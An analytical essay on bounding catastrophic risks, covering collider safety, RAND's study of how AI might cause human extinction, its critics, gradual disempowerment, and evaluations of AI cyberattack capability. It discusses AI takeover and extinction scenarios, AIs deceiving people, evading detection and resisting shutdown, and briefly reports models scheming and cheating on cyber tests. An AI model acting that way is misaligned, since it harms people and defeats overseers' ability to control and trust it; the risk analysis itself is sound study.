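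Collider safety also provides an example. Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such catastrophes are rare, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had escaped, however common the catastrophes were. They proposed a bound that avoided this problem. If catastrophes were frequent, they argued, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than the Earth did. This gave them a limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years, and from that a limit of one in a trillion per year on the risk from accelerators.

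Kent disputed the repair in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so the rate can't be inferred from its formation date. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay. The argument is stronger there because vacuum decay would also stop new planets from forming.

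### Dropping a pencil

Some people objected to this reasoning. If a tiny chance of being wrong is enough to rule out an experiment, it would seem to rule out everything else as well, because nobody can show with complete certainty that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world.

Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world. Without one, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to bring disaster, so the expected losses cancel out. They add that their own argument might be flawed, but that this would change little. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value and a 10% chance that they should raise it to one in a million. The average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

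The reply works for pencils, but less clearly for colliders. Some physicists mocked critics of the LHC by saying that quantum mechanics also allows a minute chance that the machine will produce dragons. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, called this a straw man, because the critics had a specific mechanism in mind, a particular kind of black hole that published theories allowed. Yet cancelling a collider may also do harm. Kent acknowledged that its research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, and that this chance might not be small compared with the risk.

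Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, considers a similar objection to taking catastrophic AI risks seriously, and answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The pencil is a poor comparison for probabilities that high. The objection is stronger against someone who accepts a very low bound on an AI risk but still calls for drastic action because the bound might be wrong.

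### Making the arguments more reliable

Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to lower the chance of error. If a model also predicts smaller and more common accidents, analysts can compare those predictions with the record. Other people can repeat the calculations. Best of all, other researchers can reach the same conclusion from different theories and models, so that a flaw in one argument doesn't undermine the others.

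*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) has been cited as a good example of a layered argument. It defends the safety of the LHC with a series of arguments, each of which applies if the previous one fails. Several physical theories imply that any microscopic black hole would decay almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have made similar charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible harm. If it were both stable and neutral, it would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or be a type that would already have destroyed white dwarfs, dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

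The more independent such layers are, the more they help. Two arguments that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw have a one-in-a-million chance of both being flawed, but only if their flaws are unrelated. If both rely on an assumption with a one-in-2,000 chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least one in 2,000. Kent warned that the theoretical and observational arguments for RHIC's safety overlapped in this way, because the observational bounds also used theory. Anyone weighing reasons why AI could not easily cause human extinction, the subject of RAND's study, also has to check whether they share an assumption.

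Rechecking also matters when someone applies a bound to a new case. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, repeated the black hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They found that a simplification had made the earlier calculation undercount the black holes that the Earth would trap. At the higher energy, the evidence from white dwarfs still ruled out stable charged black holes, but it did not rule out some neutral ones.

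Kent recommends using separate teams, as do Ord and colleagues. A "blue" team assesses the risk as objectively as it can, a "red" team tries to show that the danger is real, and the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, though they cite no trial that measured this.

A red team with no stake in the result would have been hard to assemble for the LHC. Johnson cites CERN's statement that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. Four of the five physicists who wrote CERN's 2008 safety review worked in its theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Kent wanted governments to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone calculated the risk of a particular experiment, and to bring in experts who had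 nothing to gain from running it.

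## What AI would have to overcome to cause human extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They started from what human extinction would require because, unlike the collider physicists, they had no natural experiments to count. They took three threats commonly seen as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI system might use each one to kill everyone.

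Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* had already described extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely, partly because even a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, would first have to overcome many physical constraints. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the academic literature on possible causes, is more guarded, concluding that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. The RAND team tried to find out how far physical limits rule out extinction by AI.

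### The hypothesis and the test

Vermeer (2025) explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article, that the team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". The team thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. A single convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis.

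A test of this kind can refute the hypothesis but not prove it. If three scenarios fail to refute it, a fourth still might. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If the team cannot tell whether a scenario would end in extinction, the hypothesis stands, so it could be true even if the chance of extinction were far higher than anyone would accept.

The team counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so they set aside the collapse of societies and global disasters that leave survivors. In effect, they assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. This spared them from guessing at the motives of systems that nobody has built.

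According to Vermeer, forecasters often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. The team doubted that such figures help make policy or reduce risk, and Vermeer offers no probability in their place.

### Warheads, disease and warming

AI might contribute to a nuclear war if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it misled the people who make those decisions, or if it gained control of weapons without permission. The study's upper limit on the damage is the same in every case because Vermeer assumes the worst case, in which AI launches all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries own. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is roughly one warhead for every 680,000 people, and many people live far from any city.

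There are also too few nuclear warheads to irradiate all the planet's usable farmland, and the fires from a nuclear war would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report, whose team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". In the article, Vermeer is slightly more cautious and writes that such a war would "most likely" fall short of causing extinction.

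The comparison with the dinosaurs is the weakest part of this argument. Less ash than the impact produced might still kill every human. But some small mammals survived the impact without stored food or warning. The comparison doesn't show how much ash people could survive, so the argument depends mainly on the number of warheads and the spread of the population.

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce the population from 8.2 billion to 3,000, a disease would have to spare only about one person in 2.7 million.

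Those two figures are hard to compare, however, because the survivors might be scattered. If the 800,000 were spread evenly through the population, a city of a million people would have only 100 of them, and a few thousand people could rebuild a population only if they found each other. Isolated communities might do better, because a group the disease never reached would survive intact.

The RAND team judged that an engineered pathogen could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help it reach most of the world quickly. The remaining obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find another way to kill them. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility".

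Ordinary climate change would not cause human extinction, even if AI made it faster, because people would move to places that were still habitable, including the poles. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would take gases with a far stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide. Such gases exist, industry can produce them in bulk, and they stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer notes that the necessary amount is smaller than the mass of plastic people make each year, so production capacity is not much of a limit. The main obstacle would be organising the work without international monitors noticing.

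The report describes this scenario as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The falsification is only potential because the team found it unclear how AI would be instrumental, a point The Sociable also quotes. If people could do the same thing without AI, the scenario shows that humanity is vulnerable, but not that AI endangers it.

The hypothesis therefore held for nuclear war, remained unresolved for disease, and was nearly refuted for warming. The results differ because even a clever attacker cannot launch more warheads than exist, whereas isolation and monitoring depend on what people do, which an intelligent opponent might be able to influence. Overall, Vermeer judged that killing everyone would be very hard for AI, though "not completely out of the realm of possibility".

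Assessing nuclear war, disease and warming separately leaves out their combinations. The report acknowledges that a capable adversary might use several methods together, in which case no single one would have to kill everybody. A combination has its own probability, which adding up the limits for each scenario alone does not cover. The report also warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The risk of extinction could then be high even if enough people had survived to rebuild.

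### Are the four requirements necessary?

From the three scenarios the team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

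According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any of these four would fail. If that is right, the chance of extinction by AI can be no higher than the chance of the least likely one. But the team did not estimate how likely any of them is, and Vermeer finds it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and they have observed systems capable of scheming and deception. The study does not show that any of the four is improbable, so the list does not set a low upper limit on the chance of extinction.

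Some items on the list may not be necessary either. The objective of causing extinction is an odd inclusion, since the team had decided not to ask whether an AI would try. They included it because they thought none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. This is convincing for disease, since it is hard to see why anyone would pursue isolated survivors without wanting everybody dead. It is less convincing for warming, because an AI might have some other reason to carry out the huge, secret industrial project that scenario needs.

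Unlike RAND, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does not assume that an AI must intend a catastrophe to cause one. In its model of a sudden loss of control, the AI does have to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that hostility is unnecessary, because a system may pursue a goal that leaves out something people need, and may find resources or freedom from interference useful for many different goals. They add that their argument is about incentives, and that separate evidence is needed to show how a particular trained system would behave.

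The objective could also belong to a person. If someone wants everyone dead and uses AI to attempt it, the AI needs no aim beyond following instructions. The report's wording covers this case because it says that "an actor", not specifically an AI, would have to seek extinction.

Control over physical systems and the ability to persuade people can partly replace each other. An AI that can get people to run a factory doesn't have to control the machinery. In the report's disease scenario, the AI needs either human assistance or generally capable robots. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI has a 5% chance of gaining control of the physical systems it needs and a 20% chance of persuading enough people to operate them. The chance of the scenario is then at most 5% if the AI needs both, and at most 25%, the sum of the two, if either is enough.

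An AI would need secrecy only as long as people could stop it if they found out. They could usually stop it if it ran on a few known machines and nobody relied on it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe conditions that would make it harder to switch off. Its activity might be spread over many systems, organisations and countries, so that stopping one part would leave the rest running. Hospitals, banks or power companies might depend on it and have no workable substitute. People could then see the danger clearly and still be unable or unwilling to act in time.

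Because humanity is protected by being widely dispersed, an AI would have to keep operating without human maintainers while it dealt with the survivors. The report considers it almost certain that, with today's infrastructure, the power stations and data centres AI depends on would stop as people died. The AI would then be disabled before it finished. Of the four requirements, this seems the hardest to meet at present.

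The AI would need to run without people only if it had work left to do after society collapsed. The report's list of minimum capabilities for the warming scenario includes organising production of the gases, hiding it, and having extinction as an objective, but not running without people, presumably because the gases would go on heating the planet by themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say of failures in general that a single action can start a process that continues after the AI has stopped. An AI with enough power over people might also keep them alive for a long time to maintain it.

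Each requirement is probably necessary, in some form, for at least one scenario, but none of them, as RAND states it, is clearly necessary for every way AI could contribute to extinction. Bounding the total risk would require at least one requirement that is clearly necessary for all of them.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's objections

The Existential Risk Observatory objected in a June 2025 critique that the RAND team had given no reason why a future AI would confine itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. It argued that the team had in effect tried to predict what a system much more intelligent than themselves would think of.

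A reader of the critique replied that even a very intelligent system would have a limited set of tools, and that anyone who thinks the list is incomplete should name what is missing. This is a fair defense of the hypothesis, which concerns scenarios that somebody can describe. It is less useful for judging the risk, since there may be a fourth method that nobody has thought of yet.

A better answer would be a limit that applies to every method, including those missing from RAND's list. The spread of the human population comes closest. Any attack would have to reach islands, deserts and remote villages, some of which would have had time to prepare. That makes extinction difficult by any method that works place by place. It gives much less protection against a change to the whole planet, such as the study's warming scenario.

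The Observatory's main objection was that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take over. Conquerors rarely kill all their opponents. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered. The Observatory argued that once an AI controlled the world, it could cause extinction by any means it liked and take as long as it needed.

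The 1940 bombing of Rotterdam is a poor guide to what conquest takes. It came on the fifth day of the German invasion, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. Their government left for London and continued the war with its allies. To gain lasting control, an AI would have to defeat or win over every major power, leaving nobody outside its control to resist.

Still, the argument doesn't depend on the exact number of deaths. Let L mean that humanity first loses control to AI. Then

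P(extinction) = P(L) × P(extinction|L) + P(not-L) × P(extinction|not-L).

RAND's limits mostly concern P(extinction|not-L). They assume that people are still free to isolate themselves, move towards the poles and inspect chemical plants. Even the count of warheads is a limit only while the stock stays the same size. If L has a 4% chance, and extinction follows in half of those cases, the total is at least 2%, however small the last term is. (These numbers are also invented.)

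The same reader objected that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons more able to kill everyone, and that the Observatory was addressing a question RAND had chosen to leave out. The reply was that a ruler can order some people to kill others, as past genocides show, and that an AI in control would not need to act quickly.

RAND could reasonably study direct methods of extinction, but such a study cannot support a general conclusion about how hard it would be for AI to cause extinction. The Observatory has to explain why an AI that already controlled the world would go on to kill everyone or let them die. Its argument therefore still depends on RAND's first requirement, though the other three matter much less.

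The Observatory also thought that the study overstated the need for capable robots, since an AI could hire or persuade people to do physical work. RAND had partly allowed for this by including persuasion on its list. Human helpers are of limited use to an AI that intends to kill everyone, because they would eventually have to help kill themselves. But they could do a great deal before they realized that, and an AI that only wanted control could offer to let them live.

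The Observatory agreed with RAND's decision to examine what AI could do instead of what it would want, and found the full report more worrying than the article. They disagree sharply on policy. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people care about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The Observatory objected that RAND was discouraging a pause and would settle for some safety research, which it considered irresponsible.

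The three scenarios cannot settle that dispute, because weighing the benefits of AI against human extinction requires some idea of how likely extinction is, which the study does not provide. Its other recommendations have firmer support. Vermeer wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful heat-trapping chemicals, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety. The first three would strengthen the obstacles identified in the study and also help against human attackers.

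### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

RAND and its critics disagree in large part because they are worried about different outcomes. The same confusion affects public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given a figure of 99.99%. RAND's findings would be relevant to such an estimate only to the extent that it refers to extinction.

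Sienicki and Sienicki define the three permanent endpoints in their accounting identity as follows:

| Endpoint | What humanity loses | What could still prevent it after serious harm has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every living human being | Survival of people somewhere, under conditions that let them continue |
| Irreversible collapse | The capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation | Knowledge, institutions and enough coordination to recover |
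| Permanent disempowerment | Meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction | Realistic ways to challenge decisions and take authority back |

These can overlap, but none implies another. For example, a few scattered groups could survive and never recover, or a large and prosperous population could permanently lose its influence over the future. Under RAND's test, a disease that left 800,000 people alive would count as a failed attempt at extinction, but under this scheme it might still be an existential catastrophe, depending on whether the survivors could rebuild.

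Sienicki and Sienicki list a series of barriers that would have to fail for a misaligned AI to cause a sudden catastrophe. A misaligned AI is one that does not respect the aims or limits its designers intended. Technical alignment fails first. Evaluation then misses the danger, or its accurate results don't influence the decision to deploy. Containment leaves the system with some way to affect the world, governance allows a dangerous deployment, and intervention comes too late or reaches too little of the system. These failures may lead to a catastrophe, but the outcome is permanent only if preservation or recovery also fails.

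The barriers are not meant as a sequence that every disaster must follow. For example, someone who misuses an AI that follows instructions perfectly has no alignment barrier to get past. Several barriers may also depend on the same institutions, information or electricity supply, and so fail together.

The last barrier differs between extinction and irreversible collapse. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why nobody would survive anywhere, and RAND's limits apply here. Some people may survive an irreversible collapse, so anyone predicting that outcome has to explain why the survivors could never regain what they need to rebuild. Failure to recover within a century doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, and neither does a low estimated chance of recovery.

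Humanity may therefore have a good chance of avoiding extinction but a much worse chance of avoiding all three outcomes. Suppose that after some catastrophe it has a 99% chance of avoiding extinction, a 90% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and an 80% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. The chance of avoiding all three is about 71% if the outcomes are independent, but could be anywhere from 69% to 80% if they are not. Even if humanity were certain to survive, that chance could not exceed 80%.

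Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route to disempowerment that needs no catastrophe. People hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems faster or more reliable. Each decision may be sensible, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could change course. The barriers to this are retained expertise, the right to contest decisions, and alternatives that people could switch to. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if those barriers disappear for good. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how likely this is, and they stress that delegating work to AI is not itself a loss of control.

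Alvin Moon, the mathematician on the extinction study, has since worked on this outcome with Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says they based their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They added AI systems to the groups and tracked how the balance between humans and AIs changed.

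They identified three ways people could lose influence. Automation may remove them from a decision, AIs may in effect become members of the group that decides, or AI may choose which options people see. Boudreaux considers the last the most subtle, because people would not know about the missing options.

People's loss of power could become irreversible because the AIs would have to give that power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. The change might happen without a dramatic moment when anyone noticed it.

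RAND's four requirements hardly apply to this process. The AI doesn't need a goal of killing anyone, it can operate openly, and people remain available to maintain it. Humanity's large numbers and wide distribution don't protect it either. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people overrule an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Boudreaux and Moon are developing "agency audits" to test how a new model would affect human decision-making where people use it.

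## Bottlenecks in cyberattacks

Researchers who study cyberattacks have a long record of real cases, which the RAND team lacked. Criminals and spies break into computer networks every day, and security companies reconstruct many of the serious intrusions in detail. Analysts can therefore see what obstacles attackers had to overcome and roughly what resources they used.

### The attack chain

An *attack chain* is the sequence of stages an attack must pass through to succeed. The defence company Lockheed Martin published a widely used version with seven stages. In it, the attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the tools (weaponization), gets them to the target (delivery) and sets them off (exploitation). The attacker then secures a lasting foothold (installation), directs the tools from outside (command and control), and finally steals, spies or destroys (actions on objectives).

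A cyberattack proceeds in stages, and an attacker who fails at one stage never reaches the next. Anything that makes one stage difficult, such as a scarce skill or an alert defender, therefore limits the whole attack. For example, defenders who fail to keep an intruder out may still catch the intruder before any data leaves the network. The attack as a whole is no more likely to succeed than its least likely stage.

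This holds only if every stage is necessary, and real attacks are less orderly than the diagram. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, catalogues attackers' methods under 14 headings. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that attackers may take these in a different order, repeat some and skip others. They therefore include a stage in their models only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

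### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used attack chains to decide which AI abilities were worth testing. Many earlier tests measured single skills, often with puzzles in which a model has to find text hidden in a small computer system. A company can't tell from a high score on such a puzzle what to defend.

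The Google DeepMind team argued that the main danger is a fall in the cost of attacks. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take experts months, and such expenses have limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. If AI makes an expensive stage of an attack cheap, many more people can afford the attack, but making a cheap stage cheaper changes little. The team proposed tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

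To choose representative attack chains, the researchers drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued across more than 20 countries. They added incident records from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, and from a research institute's list of major attacks. They then picked types of attack that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. The seven chains they chose were phishing, malicious software, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

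Choosing attack types that AI seemed likely to help with makes sense for setting priorities, but it makes the basket of seven a biased sample. A limit on the harm from these seven types would therefore not be a limit on the harm from all cyberattacks.

To find bottlenecks, the researchers went through Mandiant's reconstructions of past attacks and listed the main obstacles in each type of attack. They also asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet (2010), which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax (2017).

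For each stage, the experts estimated how many days a Google specialist of median skill would need without AI, and how much equipment and other expenses would cost. They gave each estimate as a range. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks and compared their reasoning. One expert assessed each of the other six, and a colleague commented on the result. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and counted any stage that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

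| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

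These shares limit how much AI could save at any one stage. In an attack with the average profile, a tool that made weaponization free would still leave 64% of the cost, and one that made installation free would leave 97%. AI would have to help with at least five of the seven stages to cut the cost by 90%.

The estimates are rough. The 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign accounts for most of the $525,000 average, and without it the average for that stage falls to $16,500. The 10% rule is also generous, since seven equally expensive stages would each account for 14% of the total and all count as bottlenecks. More importantly, the researchers chose attacks for their exceptional impact, so the cases show what successful attacks cost but not what stopped the attackers who failed.

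*Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) scores each of four stages of an attack from 0 to 3 by the effort an attacker would need to use AI for it, and gives the whole attack the lowest of the four scores. An attack with scores of 0, 3, 3 and 3 therefore gets a 0, the most worrying result. This is a reasonable way to find where AI will help attackers first, but an analyst judging whether AI could carry out the whole attack would need the highest score instead.

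The Google DeepMind team tried its method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, though the results are now out of date. The model solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges, including 4 of the 8 easy ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 40% of tasks that involved avoiding detection but only 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on an approach that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could make attackers faster but could not give them breakthrough abilities. They reported success rates and a chart of possible savings, but did not estimate in dollars how much the model would save an attacker.

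### Multiplying the stages

Murray and colleagues worked with probabilities as well as costs. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model estimates yearly damage from the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm a success does. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of its stages:

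P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(last stage given all earlier stages).

This formula is exact if every stage is necessary, but it is hard to estimate each stage's chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts for estimates for one of their nine models, and used a language model playing five different experts for the other eight. They recommend against basing decisions on the exact figures.

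*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives an example of how far such a product can be from other evidence. Anterola, Ball and colleagues wanted to compare AI companies' capability thresholds by working out how much harm each would allow. In one of their pathways, attackers at the middle of five skill levels take over a company's network. They took the stage values from Murray and colleagues' model of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.

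| Stage | Chance of success, given success so far | Chance of getting through this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Initial access (getting into the network) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Execution (running the attacker's software) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining more control) | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Collection (gathering data) | 0.90 | 0.12 |
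| Exfiltration (getting the data out) | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Impact (achieving the final aim) | 0.80 | 0.084 |

Anterola and colleagues also had a test result for the whole chain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by having it attack a simulated company network. The model completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, a rate of 0.60. Anterola and colleagues treat 0.084 and 0.60 as estimates of the same quantity from different methods. They leave open why the test result is about seven times higher, and they use 0.60 in their estimates of harm.

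The choice between 0.60 and 0.084 matters for this pathway and a similar one for data theft. In the illustrative model, which uses 0.60, these attacks add $18 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime if anyone can use an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview. Using 0.084 instead would lower the figure to about $2.5 billion.

The difference is too large to be due to luck. If the true success rate were 0.084, the chance of six or more successes in ten runs would be about one in 18,000. Even the three successes in an earlier round of tests would have had only about a 5% chance.

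One problem is that small errors compound over a long chain. Seven stages with a 70% chance each give about an 8% chance of overall success, while seven with a 93% chance each give 60%. An expert who slightly underestimates the chance of success at every stage will therefore greatly underestimate it for the whole attack. AISI's simulated network has 32 steps. If an analyst gave each a 95% chance, which sounds close to certain, the whole attack would have only a 19% chance.

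When stages are dependent, multiplying their pass rates can also give a much too low estimate of an attack's success rate. Suppose an attack has five stages. Half of all attackers are experts, who pass each stage 90% of the time, and half are beginners, who pass each stage 10% of the time. Researchers who tested everyone on each stage separately would find an average pass rate of 50%, and multiplying five of these gives 3%. But experts get through all five stages 59% of the time and beginners almost never do, so the true success rate is about 30%.

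The product is too low because passing one stage is evidence that the attacker is skilled. Among attackers who pass the first stage, 90% are experts, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, not 50%. Differences between targets have a similar effect, since a company that neglects one defence has probably neglected others. Dependence between stages can also make the product too high. For example, if a quick way into a network sets off an alarm, using it makes the later stages harder.

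Anterola and colleagues define each stage's probability as conditional on success in the earlier stages, which should account for dependence, but they also acknowledge neglecting the correlation between stages. Dependence is still unlikely to be the whole explanation. The least likely stage in the table has a 50% chance, so the product could rise to 0.50 at most, and only if the stages were almost perfectly dependent.

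The stage values are a more likely cause. Murray and colleagues estimated them for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, not for a network takeover. Anterola and colleagues point out that the difficult stages differ. In AISI's test, they were lateral movement and exfiltration. But varying the values for those two stages over a plausible range only moved the product between about 0.05 and 0.12.

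The test was also easier than the chain in the table. The model started inside the network, and leaving out initial access raises the product from 0.084 to 0.14. Nobody was defending the network either. The test result and the table's product are therefore only partly comparable.

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage usually gives the chance that one attempt by one route succeeds. If attackers have several ways to complete a stage, an analyst has to combine those probabilities before multiplying. For example, if two independent ways into a network each have a 40% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one works. Attackers can also try again or target another company. With a success rate of 8.4% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have a 58% chance of at least one success.

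Multiplying probability estimates for separate stages therefore does not give an upper bound on the chance of a successful attack. The probability of the least likely stage is still an upper bound, but only for a single attempt, and attackers can make more attempts as the cost of each one falls.

### Skill as a constraint in the 2026 tests

AISI calls the network that Mythos Preview attacked "The Last Ones". The simulated attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that AISI tested with a smaller computing budget, completed fewer than two steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16.

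In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, at first in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. It failed on another simulated network, one that controls industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

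The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network. It had no active security staff or defensive software, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack poorly protected companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded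 in 12 runs out of 12.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of these runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A person would need 20 hours for the easier network, which would cost about $4,800 at the salary Rodriguez and colleagues used. The comparison is loose because $50 is the cost of the quickest run, but it suggests that AI has made this kind of work much cheaper as well as easier to obtain.

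Three conditions made the December test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Someone using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra against a real company would face obstacles the test left out.

Easy tests are most informative when a model fails them, because a model that cannot take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one. In 2025, no model could finish The Last Ones, which was a strong argument that models were incapable of such attacks. If a model succeeds every time, any reassurance has to come from the safeguards, the defenders or the difficulty of getting into the network.

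Safeguards are a weaker constraint on models that anyone can download and modify. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this finding did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

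AI cyber capabilities also grew faster than AISI had forecast. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own by how long they would take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

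Skill is still a limit in some areas. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Evaluators also have to check how a model reached its goal, since AISI reported in July finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

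### Software flaws and attacks

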